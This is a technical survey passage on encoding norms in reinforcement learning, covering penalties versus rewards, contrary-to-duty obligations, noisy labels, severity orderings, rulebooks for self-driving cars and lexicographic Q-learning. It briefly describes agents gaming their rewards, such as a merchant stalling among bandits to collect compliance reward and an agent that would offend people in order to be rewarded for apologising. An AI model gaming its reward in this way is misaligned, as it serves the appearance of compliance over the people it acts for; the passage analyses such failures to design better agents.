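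Neufeld and colleagues show that this can fail on the short map with one rock and one tree. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack it. It can either fight its way out and reach the market at step 10, or keep trying to escape, which always fails, until the game ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points. Let r be the reward per step for compliance, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. No value of r makes the merchant both leave the wood alone and fight its way out. To make it leave the wood alone, r must be above 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103, as with a penalty at the tree. But the merchant fights its way out only if r is below about 60, because staying with the bandits brings the reward five more times than going to market.

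If violations are penalized instead, staying with the bandits earns nothing and is worth about -10 points, compared with about 75 for taking the ore to market. Neither policy breaks the norm, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect this comparison. The designer can therefore set the penalty as far above 103 as necessary.

A lower discount factor would also solve the problem on this map. At 0.8, any reward between about 76 and 123 works for these three policies. But a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's task, and lowering it would give late violations even less weight. Rewarding the agent only when a norm is in force would create a different problem, because an agent rewarded for each apology has a reason to offend people so that it can apologise.

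Penalties do not prevent every kind of stalling. In their 2025 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from dangerous areas on a map where every route to the market crosses one. With no other norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. It went to market once they added a norm to arrive before sunset and ranked it above the ban. Unlike the merchant that waits among the bandits to collect reward, this one stalled because going to market would have broken its only norm.

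### The fence

The rules for the holiday cottage were that there must be no fence, and that if there is a fence, it must be white. Their violation specifications are ◇fence and ◇(fence ∧ ¬white). If an inspector visits once, the violation counts are:

| Cottage | Has a fence | Has a fence that is not white |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 0 | 0 |
| White fence | 1 | 0 |
| Red fence | 1 | 1 |

Pareto dominance is enough to rank the three cottages, so the designer does not have to decide which norm is more serious. No fence is better than a white fence on the first norm and equal on the second. A white fence is equal to a red one on the first norm and better on the second. Adding up the penalties gives the same ranking for any positive penalties a and b, since the totals are 0 for no fence, -a for a white fence and -(a + b) for a red one.

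The grading depends on keeping the two norms separate. A designer who combined them into one compliance specification would write □¬fence ∧ □(fence → white). If there is never a fence, the second half is true, so the formula is equivalent to □¬fence. The duty to paint the fence white then has no effect, and white and red fences are equally bad.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the same structure on the merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, hand over its goods instead of fighting. The game forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods as the second norm requires. It then avoided another, although the route through it offered more resources. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant would have gone through the second area without the reset, because the first violation would already have made further punishment certain.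 In 2025 they repeated the test with penalties that an algorithm had calculated from the map, and noted that the order of the two norms did not matter.

In some contrary-to-duty cases, the designer still has to judge how severe the violations are. Suppose the inspector visits every day. A white fence that stands for ten days gives counts of (10, 0), and a red fence that the owner pulls down after three days gives (3, 3). Neither dominates the other, so the designer has to decide which is worse. The same happens if making amends for one violation requires breaking a third norm, for example if the only white paint in the shop is toxic to fish.

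### An earlier approach with weighted automata

Kasenberg and Scheutz had already combined temporal logic with MDPs to deal with conflicting norms. Existing planners could find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula. But if the norms conflict, the probability of satisfying all of them may be zero for every policy, so such a planner would score a good policy the same as a terrible one.

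In the model, a norm is a pair of a weight and a formula that describes compliance. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in the same state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight for each suspended step. The violation cost of a run is the discounted sum of these penalties. The planner looks for a policy that minimizes expected violation cost while satisfying each norm's formula over the steps where that norm is not suspended.

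For example, the vacuum-cleaning robot again receives a penalty of 1 for each step the floor is dirty and 200 for damage to itself. The norm not to let people come to harm has a weight of 40,000. Suppose the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. Now suppose it finds broken glass and cannot warn the person next door, who has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up at once and accepts the damage.

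Neufeld and colleagues point out that Kasenberg and Scheutz do not mention contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's construction can still rank the fence violations by severity. An agent with a white fence only has to suspend the first norm, while an agent with a red fence has to suspend both and incurs both weights. The ranking in this example depends on each norm having its own automaton and its own penalty, which both methods provide.

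The practical differences matter more. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent knows all the transition probabilities, which they admit is rare in practice, and that someone has supplied the formulas and weights. The time and memory their method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm doubles the number of actions, because the agent can keep or suspend it, so with ten norms there are 1,024 versions of every ordinary action. They suggest lexicographic orders as an alternative to weights but leave this to later work.

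### The cost of remembering

Normative restraining bolts multiply the states of the MDP, though not its actions. If the automaton for norm i has nᵢ states, the extended MDP can have up to |S| × n₁ × … × n_N states. Ten norms with three-state automata can multiply the number of states by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Actual growth can be much smaller. Because of the reset, the automaton for the market norm never remains in Broken, which leaves two usable states. Ten such norms multiply the number of states in the MDP by at most 1,024. The automaton for a punctual obligation has only an initial and a final state, so after the reset a single state remains and the MDP doesn't grow. The exponential growth therefore comes from norms that depend on the past. In the worst case, translating a formula into an automaton also produces a number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.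 Neufeld and colleagues report that the automata remain manageable for many, if not most, norms, because the norms' formulas contain few temporal operators.

A neural network can avoid storing a separate value for every combination of states. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues give the network one extra input for each state of each automaton, so ten three-state automata add 30 inputs. The network still has to learn how to behave in different combinations, but it can generalise from one to another.

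### Errors in the labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. In a computer game they are, because the program has the merchant's exact location. A real robot has to infer them from cameras and other sensors, and the results are sometimes wrong. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection could supply the labels, but warn that false positives would cause unwarranted punishments and false negatives would cause missed ones. Both can slow learning and produce a worse policy.

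For a punctual norm, one wrong label affects one step, but an automaton with memory can carry the error into later steps. If the merchant's camera fails to detect the market at step 4 of the trace above, the automaton stays in Pending, and the merchant receives a penalty at step 5 for a norm it has kept. If the camera labels a roadside barn as the market at step 1, the automaton returns to Idle, and the merchant receives no penalty for the real violation at step 2. The agent also needs correct labels after training, because its policy depends on the state of the automaton.

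Researchers have studied this problem in reward machines, which are similar automata that assign rewards for sequences of events. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a miner that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it goes to the depot too early and fails. A more robust miner would allow for the uncertainty by digging in several places before going to the depot. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) presents a method for learning the machine itself from unreliable labels. Neufeld and colleagues expect that techniques from reward machines would need significant adaptation to work for norms.

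False alarms do the most damage when real violations are rare. Suppose the hospital robot's collision detector never misses a collision but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 steps. The shared path takes 20 steps and the lawn route 30. The detector will report an average of 0.021 collisions per trip on the path, of which 0.001 are real, and 0.030 on the lawn route, of which none are. A robot trained on these reports would treat the path as safer, although the robot can hit someone only on the path.

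## Ordering outcomes by the severity of their violations

With correct labels, an agent can tell which norms it is breaking at any moment. It may be breaking several at once, but a severity order compares only single norms. For example, a designer may rank letting an intruder through as worse than exposing a drone, but not say how it compares with both exposing the drone and leaving a post unwatched. Gasparini and colleagues give a rule that uses the comparisons of single norms to compare whole situations.

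### From norms to worlds

In the harbour model, a surveillance drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted stretch of water. They have five norms.

| Norm | What it requires | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | The drone monitors the area. | Low |
| O2 | If the drone is not monitoring, the helicopter does. | Middle |
| O3 | If the agents detect an intruding boat, at least one of them intercepts it. | High |
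| O4 | If nobody intercepts the boat, someone reports it to headquarters. | High |
| O5 | The drone does not reveal its location. | Low |

The severity order is partial, because the designer has not compared O3 with O4 or O1 with O5.

A world is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here with an intruder present. Let V(w) be the set of norms that the agents break in world w, and let A ≻ B mean that breaking norm A is more severe than breaking norm B. World w is better than world w′ if two conditions hold:

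- V(w′) contains at least one norm that is not in V(w).
- For every norm B that is in V(w) but not in V(w′), some norm A that is in V(w′) but not in V(w) satisfies A ≻ B.

In words, the agents break at least one norm only in w′, and every norm they break only in w is less severe than some norm they break only in w′. Norms they break in both worlds do not affect the comparison.

Suppose that in one world the drone keeps monitoring and someone reports the boat, but nobody intercepts it, so the agents break only O3. In another world the drone intercepts the boat while the helicopter takes over the monitoring. The drone has left its post and shown itself, so the agents break O1 and O5. The second world is better despite having more violations, because O3 outranks both O1 and O5.

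Now suppose the helicopter intercepts the boat and nobody monitors the area, which violates O1 and O2. Interception by the drone, which violates O1 and O5, is also better than this outcome, because violating O2 is more severe than violating O5.

As with the white and red fences, the contrary-to-duty norm O4 requires no extra judgement about severity. If nobody intercepts or reports the boat, the agents break both O3 and O4, but if they report it without intercepting it, they break only O3, so reporting is better.

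An earlier rule, in the 2016 paper by Gasparini and colleagues, required one norm broken in the worse world to outrank all the norms broken only in the better one. That rule can give inconsistent results. Suppose A ≻ a and B ≻ b, and the designer has compared no other pairs. Breaking A and B is then worse than breaking A and b, which is worse than breaking a and b. But breaking A and B does not count as worse than breaking a and b, because neither A nor B outranks both a and b. The later rule lets A outrank a while B outranks b, and Gasparini and colleagues prove that the order it produces is transitive and has no cycles.

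### Sorting worlds into levels

A planner needs a number for each world, so Gasparini and colleagues sort the worlds into levels. A world is at level 1 if no other world is better. Otherwise, its level is one more than the highest level number among the worlds better than it. An algorithm can find the levels in order by repeatedly removing all the worlds that have nothing better among those left.

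The harbour has 15 levels. Gasparini and colleagues list some of them, and the others follow from the rule.

| Other norms broken | Boat intercepted | Boat only reported (O3 broken) | Neither (O3 and O4 broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| O1 or O5, but not both | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| O1 and O5 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| O1 and O2 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| O1, O2 and O5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Every world in which someone intercepts the boat is better than every world in which nobody does. The only incomparable pairs are worlds that differ in whether the agents break O1 or O5, and the worlds in each pair share a level.

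### Three histories

Levels order single moments, but a plan produces a history, which is a series of worlds. Treating each level number as a penalty and adding them up can rank histories incorrectly, as Gasparini and colleagues show using three histories of three steps each.

| History | Levels visited | Sum | Steps at level 6 | Steps at level 4 | Steps at level 3 | Steps at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
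| h₁ | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the sum will choose h₁, the only history that reaches level 6. This repeats the additive fallacy, with level numbers in place of fines. On the harbour's levels, the agent would let a boat go unintercepted for one step to avoid some lapses in monitoring and concealment.

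Comparing the worst level first reverses the order. History h₁ comes last because it is the only one with a step at level 6. The other two have no steps at level 5, and h₃ is the best of the three because it has one step at level 4 while h₂ has two.

### Rewards in powers of epsilon

Planners for MDPs work by adding up rewards. To make the sums respect the levels, Gasparini and colleagues borrow a device from Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, who designed it for problems where only rough estimates of costs and probabilities are available. It is the source of the tiny quantity ε in the 2016 model, where the costs of successive levels, from the worst down, are 1, ε, ε² and so on. If there are Λ levels, a state at level i has the reward

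R = -ε^(Λ - i).

With six levels, the three histories have these totals:

- h₁: -1 - 2ε⁵
- h₂: -2ε² - ε⁵
- h₃: -ε² - 2ε³

One total is greater than another if it is greater for every sufficiently small ε. This holds when the lowest power of ε left after subtracting the second total from the first has a positive coefficient. Here h₃ is greater than h₂, which is greater than h₁. With ε = 0.01, the totals for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are about -1, -0.0002 and -0.000102.

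Each coefficient is minus the number of steps at that level, so the totals can be written as vectors with the worst level first: (-1, 0, 0, 0, 0, -2) for h₁, (0, 0, -2, 0, 0, -1) for h₂ and (0, 0, -1, -2, 0, 0) for h₃. Comparing the totals in powers of ε is the same as comparing the vectors lexicographically. The powers separate the entries much as decimal places separate digits, except that an entry of ten or more never carries over into the next place.

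The coefficients are necessary as well as the powers. Bonet and Pearl point out that orders of magnitude alone do not grow when added, so they cannot distinguish policies. If the planner recorded only that h₂ and h₃ each had a penalty of order ε², the two histories would tie, even though h₂ has twice as many steps at level 4.

Bonet and Pearl also write probabilities in powers of ε, so an unlikely event might have a probability of ε. Gasparini and colleagues use ordinary probabilities, which give rare violations much more weight. With six levels, an unlikely step at level 6 has an expected penalty of ε × 1 = ε in Bonet and Pearl's scheme, the same as a certain step at level 5. With an ordinary probability of 0.001, its expected penalty is 0.001, which is worse than any number of certain steps at level 5.

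### The harbour experiment

Gasparini and colleagues test their planners on a decentralised partially observable MDP, in which several agents share one reward but each chooses its actions based on its own incomplete observations. Finding the best joint policy is intractable in general, so they adapt an existing approximate method that builds plans backwards from the last step and keeps only a few candidates at each stage (two in their experiment).

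They compare two ways of improving a candidate plan, both using linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

- The magnitude method replaces ε with 1/ρ, where ρ is a large ordinary number, so that each total becomes a single number. It then solves one linear program. A large enough ρ always exists, but the proof that Gasparini and colleagues cite does not show how to find it. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a similar parameter for driving rules, raising it until the weights of the less important rules become negligible.
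- The greedy method solves one linear program per level, starting with the worst. Each program must preserve what the earlier ones achieved. The method stops at the first level where some violations remain, and does nothing further about the lesser levels.

They also compare two heuristics for choosing the situations in which to evaluate the candidates. The standard heuristic selects situations the agents are likely to reach. The new one, most-critical-states, selects only those likely to lead to the most severe violations.

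In the simulation, intruding boats move between an unrestricted area and the restricted one. At each step, a boat outside enters the restricted area with probability 0.11, and a boat inside leaves with probability 0.3. An agent sees a boat in its own area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is monitoring. Intercepting or reporting takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. Each run lasts 20 steps, and Gasparini and colleagues repeated every condition 20 times. The average planning times, in seconds, were:

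| Agents | Intruding boats | Magnitude, standard | Magnitude, critical states | Greedy, standard | Greedy, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 185 | 147 | 112 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 7,609 | 5,376 | 4,985 | 3,236 |

In the largest problem, the greedy method and the new heuristic together cut planning time by 57%. The new heuristic was significantly faster in every case, but the greedy method was only with three agents. With two agents and three boats, the team cannot intercept every boat if all three enter at once. Gasparini and colleagues suggest that the greedy method helps little when severe violations are so hard to rule out.

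They report no significant difference in policy quality, with a p-value of 1.000. Their published averages are hard to reconcile with this. With three agents and two boats, the average value ranges from -3.68 × 10⁻²⁰ to -2.61 × 10⁻²⁰, a gap more than three times the largest standard deviation. The new heuristic did better in that case, but with three agents and three boats its values were about 3% worse. The saving in time is well supported, but the claim that quality does not suffer is less secure. The reported values also give very little weight to less severe violations, so they would barely change if stopping early led the greedy method to commit more of them.

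This experiment compares solvers using the same severity-based reward in every run, so it does not test whether severity levels lead to better conduct than fines. Testing that would require a second team planning with fines in the same harbour, and a count of both teams' violations at each level. Gasparini and colleagues also compare their policies with random ones, which were far worse, but this comparison shows only that the planner works.

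### Comparisons that nobody made

Numbering the levels preserves every comparison that the severity order implies. It can also add comparisons that the designer never made.

Suppose a designer of delivery robots ranks wrecking a parked car as worse than scratching one, and has no view on how either compares with injuring a dog. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two concerns that may be incomparable. Under the rule for worlds, wrecking a car is neither better nor worse than injuring a dog, but the levels rank it as worse. Scratching a car and injuring a dog are both at level 2, because only full compliance is better than either. Wrecking a car is at level 3, because scratching one is better. A robot that compares the worst level first will therefore injure any number of dogs, one at a time, to avoid wrecking one car.

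Now suppose the designer adds two minor norms, one against frightening a dog and a less serious one against waking a dog. Waking a dog is at level 2, frightening one at level 3 and doing both at level 4, which moves injuring a dog to level 5. Wrecking a car stays at level 3. The robot will now wreck any number of cars to avoid injuring one dog, although the designer still has not compared cars with dogs. The priority depends on how many lesser norms the designer has written.

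This problem does not arise in the harbour, because its norms fall into clear layers and incomparable worlds only tie. Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge another problem there. Breaking both O1 and O5 puts a world at level 3, while breaking only one of them puts it at level 2. A plan that breaks both norms in one step and complies in the other 19 therefore ranks below a plan that breaks one of them in all 20 steps. This happens even though neither norm outranks the other and the second plan contains ten times as many violations.

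Gasparini and colleagues reply that they aim to limit the consequences of violations, not to minimise sanctions, and that violations at higher levels are meant to have worse consequences. Simultaneous violations can be worse than separate ones, as when two safety devices fail together. But they concede that a higher level does not guarantee worse consequences, and under a strict order between levels, no number of lower-level violations can outweigh a single higher-level one.

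Gasparini and colleagues also describe ranking the norms instead of the worlds and counting the violations at each rank, which gives the vector with one component per severity level. The harbour's vector would then have three components instead of 15, and the two plans would have 2 and 20 violations in the last component, so the first plan would be better. But leaving a boat unreported for one step, which breaks O3 and O4, would be as bad as reporting but not intercepting it for two steps. Gasparini and colleagues do not see how this reward could make breaking a contrary-to-duty norm worse than breaking the primary one. A designer could give O4 its own component above O3, but would then have to make a judgement about severity that the original rule does not need.

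### Rulebooks

The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues order outcomes in almost the same way, but they use degrees of violation. Let r(x) be the degree to which outcome x violates rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). If every degree of violation is 0 or 1, the strict version of this order agrees with the rule for comparing worlds.

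The order of outcomes depends on how the rules are prioritized. If no rule has priority over another, x is better than y only when it Pareto-dominates y. If the priorities form a single chain, the order is lexicographic. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, point out that many robots need something in between, such as an order in which avoiding collisions comes first but neither travel time nor energy use has priority over the other.

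Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that comes up behind a stationary obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Their rulebook ranks not being blocked first and path length last, with lane keeping and clearance in between and incomparable with each other. Path a is then the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Path b is incomparable with both c and d. Sorting these paths into levels would put b and c at level 1, d at level 2 and a at level 3, so b would rank above d even though the two are incomparable under the rulebook. If c were unavailable, d would move up to level 1 and tie with b.

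Censi and colleagues have developers add priorities, rather than number the levels, until the order is total, as their planner requires. The paths from best to worst are b, c, d, a if lane keeping comes before clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance comes first. They prove that adding priorities never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. The same holds for merging rules of equal rank and for adding a new rule below all the others. The car still ends up with a total order, but a person has chosen each new priority and can defend or change it.

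They tested such choices on a Renault Zoe research car. When clearance ranked first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle at a safe distance. When lane keeping ranked first, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close. In another test, two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car needed almost 13 metres to stop at the maximum braking the test allowed. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to hit the vehicle in the opposite lane because swerving gave the car more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above those caused by others, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Unlike the harbour experiment, these tests changed the priorities and kept the planner the same. They show that the order of priorities affects what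 the car does, but they don't establish which order is right.

Developers may have many such choices to make. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, likewise offers its orderings only as reference baselines, because different driving situations call for different priorities.

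A planner can also leave the order partial and return every path that no other path beats. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues warn that the number of such paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Their algorithm returns a smaller set that includes, for each unbeaten path, at least one path within a chosen tolerance of it, and it runs more than a hundred times faster than existing methods. A generous tolerance can undermine the priorities among the rules. In one of their examples, path y scores 1 on all three rules, while path x scores 1.9 on the most important rule and 2 on the other two. If the tolerance lets scores double, x counts as an acceptable substitute for y, although it violates every rule more.

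## Planning and learning under a strict severity order

When the designer has ranked all the norms by severity with no ties, the agent can look for a policy that comes first in the lexicographic order.

### The prioritized compliance policy

Neufeld and colleagues call this a prioritized compliance policy. Number the norms from 1, the most severe, to N, the least severe, and let V_i^π(s) be the value of the violation component for norm i. Let Π₁ be the set of all policies, and define smaller sets one after another:

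Π_(i+1) = the policies in Π_i that have the highest V_i in every state.

A prioritized compliance policy is any policy in Π_(N+1), the set of policies that remains after applying all N norms. Like maximal compliance, this definition leaves out the task reward, which the designer can add as one more component after the norms.

Unlike a maximally compliant policy, a prioritized compliance policy exists even when the norms conflict. Neufeld and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of norms. With a single norm, a prioritized compliance policy is an optimal policy for that norm. For each further norm, they keep only the remaining policies that are best for that norm.

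The induction needs a single policy that is optimal in every state, and every finite discounted MDP has one for any given reward. A policy is optimal for norm 1 in every state exactly when it uses only actions with the highest optimal Q-value for norm 1 in each state. Deleting all other actions therefore leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy is optimal for norm 1. This MDP is also finite and discounted, so it has a policy that is optimal for norm 2 in every state, and the same argument applies to each later norm.

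Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove a more general result. If a finite MDP has lexicographically ordered rewards and discount factors below 1, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is optimal from every state. They contrast this with a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of others within set limits. The best policy may then depend on where the agent starts and may have to randomise. For example, if the hospital wanted the highest task reward with at most one collision in 2,000 trips, the medicine robot's best policy would be to toss a coin between the shared path and the lawn route, for an average task reward of 8.

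### Solving a known MDP one component at a time

The existence argument is also a procedure for an agent that knows the transition probabilities:

```
for every state s:
    allowed(s) = all actions available in s

for i = 1 to N + 1:          # norms by severity, then the task reward
    solve the MDP for component i alone, using only allowed actions
    for every state s:
        best = highest Q_i(s, a) among the actions a in allowed(s)
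        allowed(s) = the actions in allowed(s) with Q_i(s, a) = best

return a policy that takes any action in allowed(s) in each state s
```

Each pass through the main loop solves an ordinary MDP, so standard methods apply. With ten norms and a task reward, the planner solves eleven MDPs, each with no more actions than the one before.

For the medicine robot, the only choice is at the start of the trip:

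| Component | Waiting | Lawn route | Shared path | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a person | 0 | 0 | -0.001 | Waiting, lawn route |
| Delivers late | -1 | 0 | – | Lawn route |
| Steps on the lawn | – | -6 | – | Lawn route |
| Task reward | – | 6 | – | Lawn route |

The planner first removes the shared path, because it carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision, and then removes waiting, because it makes the delivery late. Only the lawn route is left when the planner reaches the norm about grass, so the robot would take it even if it meant 600 steps on the lawn. If the hospital ranked the norm about grass highest, the planner would remove the lawn route first and then the shared path, and the robot would wait.

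The procedure also guides the robot sensibly after a violation, because it filters the actions in every state. Once the robot has missed its deadline, all its remaining options are equally late, so filtering on lateness removes none of them. The procedure then filters on the norm about grass, and the robot keeps off the lawn.

### One Q-function per component

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn a Q-function for each component of the reward vector. In each state, it keeps the actions with the highest Q₁, then those among them with the highest Q₂, and so on. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced this kind of ranked reinforcement learning in 1998.

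The learning rule also has to change. Ordinary Q-learning updates an estimate using the best next action, but the update for component i must use the best action among those that components 1 to i - 1 leave available. Otherwise, the estimate will be based on actions the agent will never take.

Suppose the hospital has two doors. The front door leads to the lawn, and the back door leads to a spot where the robot can either take the shared path or wait. The doors tie on collisions, since the robot can avoid a collision through either one. If the lateness update considers every action, the doors also tie on lateness, because the robot would deliver on time by the shared path. The robot then chooses the back door to spare the lawn. Once there, it rejects the shared path as too dangerous, waits, and delivers late. With the restricted update, the back door has a lateness value of -1, so the robot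 uses the front door.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present a family of algorithms for ranked rewards, some of which learn Q-functions with this restricted update. They prove that the algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies in the limit of training. An agent that stops training earlier has to act on estimates.

### When exact ties disappear

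A lesser norm affects the choice only if some actions tie on all the graver ones. If the agent stores its value estimates in a table that starts at 0, actions that never lead to a violation keep a value of exactly 0, so they tie. Estimation errors break most other ties. If two routes carry the same one-in-a-thousand risk, the agent might estimate their values at -0.0011 and -0.0009, and it will then take the second route whatever the lesser norms require. A neural network usually adds small errors even to values that should be 0.

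The Q-learning methods of Skalse and colleagues therefore keep every action whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best. The tolerance has to be larger than the errors in the estimates but smaller than the differences that matter. For the medicine robot, it must be below 0.001, or the shared path will pass the first filter.

To get the standard error of the collision risk down to 0.0003, the robot would need about 11,000 trips on the shared path and would hit about 11 people, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Because serious violations are often rare, the component at the top of the order can easily be the hardest to estimate.

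A constant learning rate makes this worse. If each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the latest result, one collision takes it from 0 to -0.2, and 27 safe trips bring it back above -0.0005. An agent with a tolerance of 0.0005 would then treat the path as no more dangerous than the lawn until the next collision.

Tolerances also add up, because the agent can use the full tolerance at every step. If a robot accepts an extra collision risk of 0.0001 at each of 30 steps, the total is 0.003, three times the risk of the shared path. With a discount factor γ, the total loss can reach τ/(1 - γ), which is 100τ when γ is 0.99. The estimates for the top component leave out this loss, because the update is calculated as if the agent will take the best action for that component from the next step onward.

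### Slack

A designer can instead decide how much the agent may give up in total. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) defines this allowance, called slack, as the amount by which the value of a more important component may fall below its optimum so that less important ones can improve. The model also lets the order depend on the state. In manufacturing, for instance, quality might come first with no slack at a critical stage, while cost comes first with some slack at other stages. For norms, this would let a designer rank speeding as more severe near a school than on a motorway.

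Wray and colleagues tested their planner on a benchmark for semi-autonomous driving. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein later used slack to reduce negative side effects, which are harms that the agent's model leaves out. They reported success in three test domains.

A total allowance is hard to enforce with a filter that works step by step. By the arithmetic above, an agent that must not lose more than δ in total can give up only (1 - γ)δ at each step. Suppose the hospital sets a slack of 0.002 collisions per trip, twice the shared path's risk of 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, the allowance per step is 0.00002. The robot takes on the path's whole risk in a single decision, so the filter still rejects it. The designer could raise the allowance per step until the filter accepts the path, but would then lose the bound on the total. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective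 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises slack because the guarantees no longer hold if the designer ignores the bounds.

Also in 2015, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed solving the problem instead as a series of constrained MDPs. The planner finds the best value for the top component, then optimises each later component in turn while keeping the earlier ones within their slack. This enforces the total slack directly, but the best policy may again be random. With a slack of 0.0005 collisions per trip, the medicine robot would toss a coin to choose between the lawn and the path.

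### Thresholds

Another way to loosen the order is to say how good is good enough. In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a simplification of Gábor's method by Vamplew and colleagues, the designer sets a threshold Cᵢ for each component except the last. The agent then compares actions by

CQᵢ(s, a) = min(Qᵢ(s, a), Cᵢ),

so that all values above the threshold tie. If the hospital sets the collision threshold at -0.002, all three of the robot's options tie on collisions. Lateness removes waiting, the norm about grass removes the lawn route, and the robot takes the shared path. A threshold is an absolute level, whereas slack is relative to the best the agent can achieve.

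Thresholds can cause violations because a Q-value counts only future reward. Suppose the hospital allows six steps on the grass per trip, and the robot meets two lawns that each take four steps to cross. It has to cross the first but could go round the second. When it reaches the second lawn, crossing has a value of -4, which is within the threshold of -6. The two routes therefore tie, so the robot takes the quicker one across the grass and finishes the trip with eight steps on the grass, two over the limit.

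The designer can fix this by adding the number of steps so far to the state, provided that the limit applies to each trip. If it applies to the average over many trips, this count is not enough, because whether a step is acceptable can also depend on what happens on other trips, which the state does not record. Suppose sprinklers make the first lawn take either two or six steps, with equal probability, and the hospital wants an average of at most four. A robot that always goes round the second lawn meets this limit exactly. If it instead cuts a two-step corner off the second lawn after every two-step crossing, those trips still take only four steps each, but the average rises to five.

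Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon explain in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* that thresholds are one case of a wider problem. When an agent combines its objectives in a non-linear way, a policy that always does the same thing in the same state may not be the best one. Their example is a delivery truck whose score is the number of deliveries to the less-served of its two clients. Under such a policy, a truck with no memory always serves the same client and scores 0. Choosing a client at random each day would be fair on average, but one client would still get nothing on any given day.

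Clipping values at a threshold can also distort learning. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the update proposed by Gábor and colleagues is only an approximation, because it treats an inequality as an equality. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to no violations, with a value of 0, or four violations, with a value of -4, and the threshold is -2. The average value is -2, which just meets the threshold. But if the agent clips the values before averaging them, the 0 becomes -2, the average becomes -3, and the action appears to miss the threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that thresholded Q-learning performs poorly in most cases, and attributes this to values that depend on the past as well as the current state.

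A violation component with a threshold of 0 avoids these problems because its values are never above 0, so clipping doesn't change them. The agent then minimises the expected number of violations.

### Pac-Man with a single violation component

In 2022, Neufeld used a threshold of 0 for the Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts. The agent learns one Q-function for violations and another for the game score, and filters its actions by violations first.

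Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling it doubles every violation value, so the same actions remain optimal. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune a fine, which is an advantage over a single weighted reward. But the proof assumes that every violation has the same penalty, and larger penalties for graver violations would bring back the problem with fines.

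The component also fails on contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the agent ought to do a and, failing that, ought to do b, but it could also do c. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the theorem prover derives from the duty to do a that b and c are both forbidden, and the agent gets the same penalty for either. Conflicts between norms are another difficulty, because if the stronger norm overrides the weaker one, following the stronger one counts as full compliance and the agent has no reason to avoid getting into the conflict. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but suggests that an agent whose own actions led to the conflict might deserve some penalty.

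The test used a 5 × 3 maze with one ghost that moves at random. After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 68.5% | 851 |
| Violations first | 82.0% | 142 |
| Score only, with forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 0 |
| Violations first, with forbidden moves blocked | 86.3% | 1 |

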